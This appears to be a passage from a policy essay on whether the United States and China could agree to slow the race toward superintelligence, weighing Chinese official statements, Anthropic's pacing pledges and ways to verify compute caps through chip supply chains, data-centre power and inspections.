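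AI companies are in a similar position, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume, since a handful of the people driving the race say it is extremely dangerous. The endorsements of September 12 give her some support, but they came from men who run American companies. China's government would also have to agree, and it has never said it wants to slow down.

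### Are China's signals more than words?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is more hopeful about China. Its April 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, collects statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists and concludes that China has signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017.

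Much of the list is familiar, including Ding Xuexiang's "gray rhino" remark and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The item most relevant to a slowdown is a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador there. He said AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that mankind needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Since the memo appeared, Xi has spoken about preventing loss of control and *Qiushi* has published its warning about human survival.

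None of the statements in the memo commits China to slowing AI development. China could make all of them without intending to slow down, because they also help it criticise American chip controls and look responsible to developing countries.

The memo refutes the claim that Chinese officials refuse to discuss the subject. Public statements also have some practical use, since an official in Beijing who wants to propose a joint limit can now quote Xi. But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but still don't take superintelligence seriously, and reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". A speed limit would restrict work that these companies regard as normal engineering.

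A signal is convincing if an insincere government would lose too much by sending it. Beijing could hold back a commercially valuable model because it failed a test for biological misuse, and publish the result. It could also make such tests a legal condition of release, or tell other governments in advance about its largest training runs.

American signals deserve the same scrutiny. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, points out that the 14 days are far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the promises to cost much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is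 willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The six-week delay is a more serious sacrifice, because Anthropic's lead over the best Chinese model is a matter of months. But Anthropic still wants the chip controls kept, which an official in Beijing would notice.

### Who could check a limit?

A limit on computing power is the easiest to verify, because large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the electrical capacity of new data centres, because self-improving AI will need huge amounts of new capacity. Beijing would probably want a larger allowance than Washington, since an equal cap would preserve an American advantage in installed computing power of roughly seven to one, and China's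 less efficient chips would do less computing with the same electricity.

South Korea could independently check the chip counts in Taiwan's production records. Nvidia's B200, for example, carries eight stacks of fast memory. If TSMC reported making a million of these processors in a year but the memory makers had sold 8.8 million stacks for them, inspectors would have to find out where the extra 800,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 unreported chips, had gone.

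Chipmakers might resist inspections. When the US government asked them for supply chain data in 2021, TSMC and the Korean firms withheld confidential information about their customers. Taiwan and South Korea would probably have to pass laws before inspectors could see that information.

Japan could track the machines and chemicals that new chip factories need. It has required export licences for many advanced chipmaking machines since 2023, so its officials already know much of the market. Tracking them would be particularly useful for estimating what factories in China can produce. China would see the tracking as another form of containment unless the United States accepted similar checks.

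The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities without recognising Taiwan as a state, which offers a precedent for chip inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the agency, which works under an arrangement involving the United States and treats its relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental. Beijing could allow a similar arrangement for chips, or it could block any agreement that gave Taipei a formal role.

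China could do more than any other East Asian country to make a limit work or fail. Chips that SMIC makes for Huawei would not appear in Taiwanese or Korean records, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and data centres. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, and the countries that host those computers would have to report on that use.

A speed limit on self-improvement would be much harder to verify than a cap on computing power. Two laboratories could use the same chips and the same amount of electricity while one serves customers and the other trains its next model. Outsiders would need to see a laboratory's records or place evaluators inside, as Anthropic has begun to allow. DeepSeek is unlikely to admit American evaluators, or Anthropic Chinese ones. Each government could supervise its own laboratories and exchange reports with the other, but each would then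 have to trust the other's supervisors, and McGuire's doubts about Chinese good faith would apply in full.

A waiting period between model releases would be easy to monitor, but a company could obey it while using unreleased models for its own research. Some measures short of a slowdown need less trust. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can make the race safer without slowing it, and that America can pursue this without trusting China or sharing its frontier models. Tests for biological misuse are a good candidate, because a government benefits from testing its own country's models whatever its rival does. Such tests would be useful but would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants.
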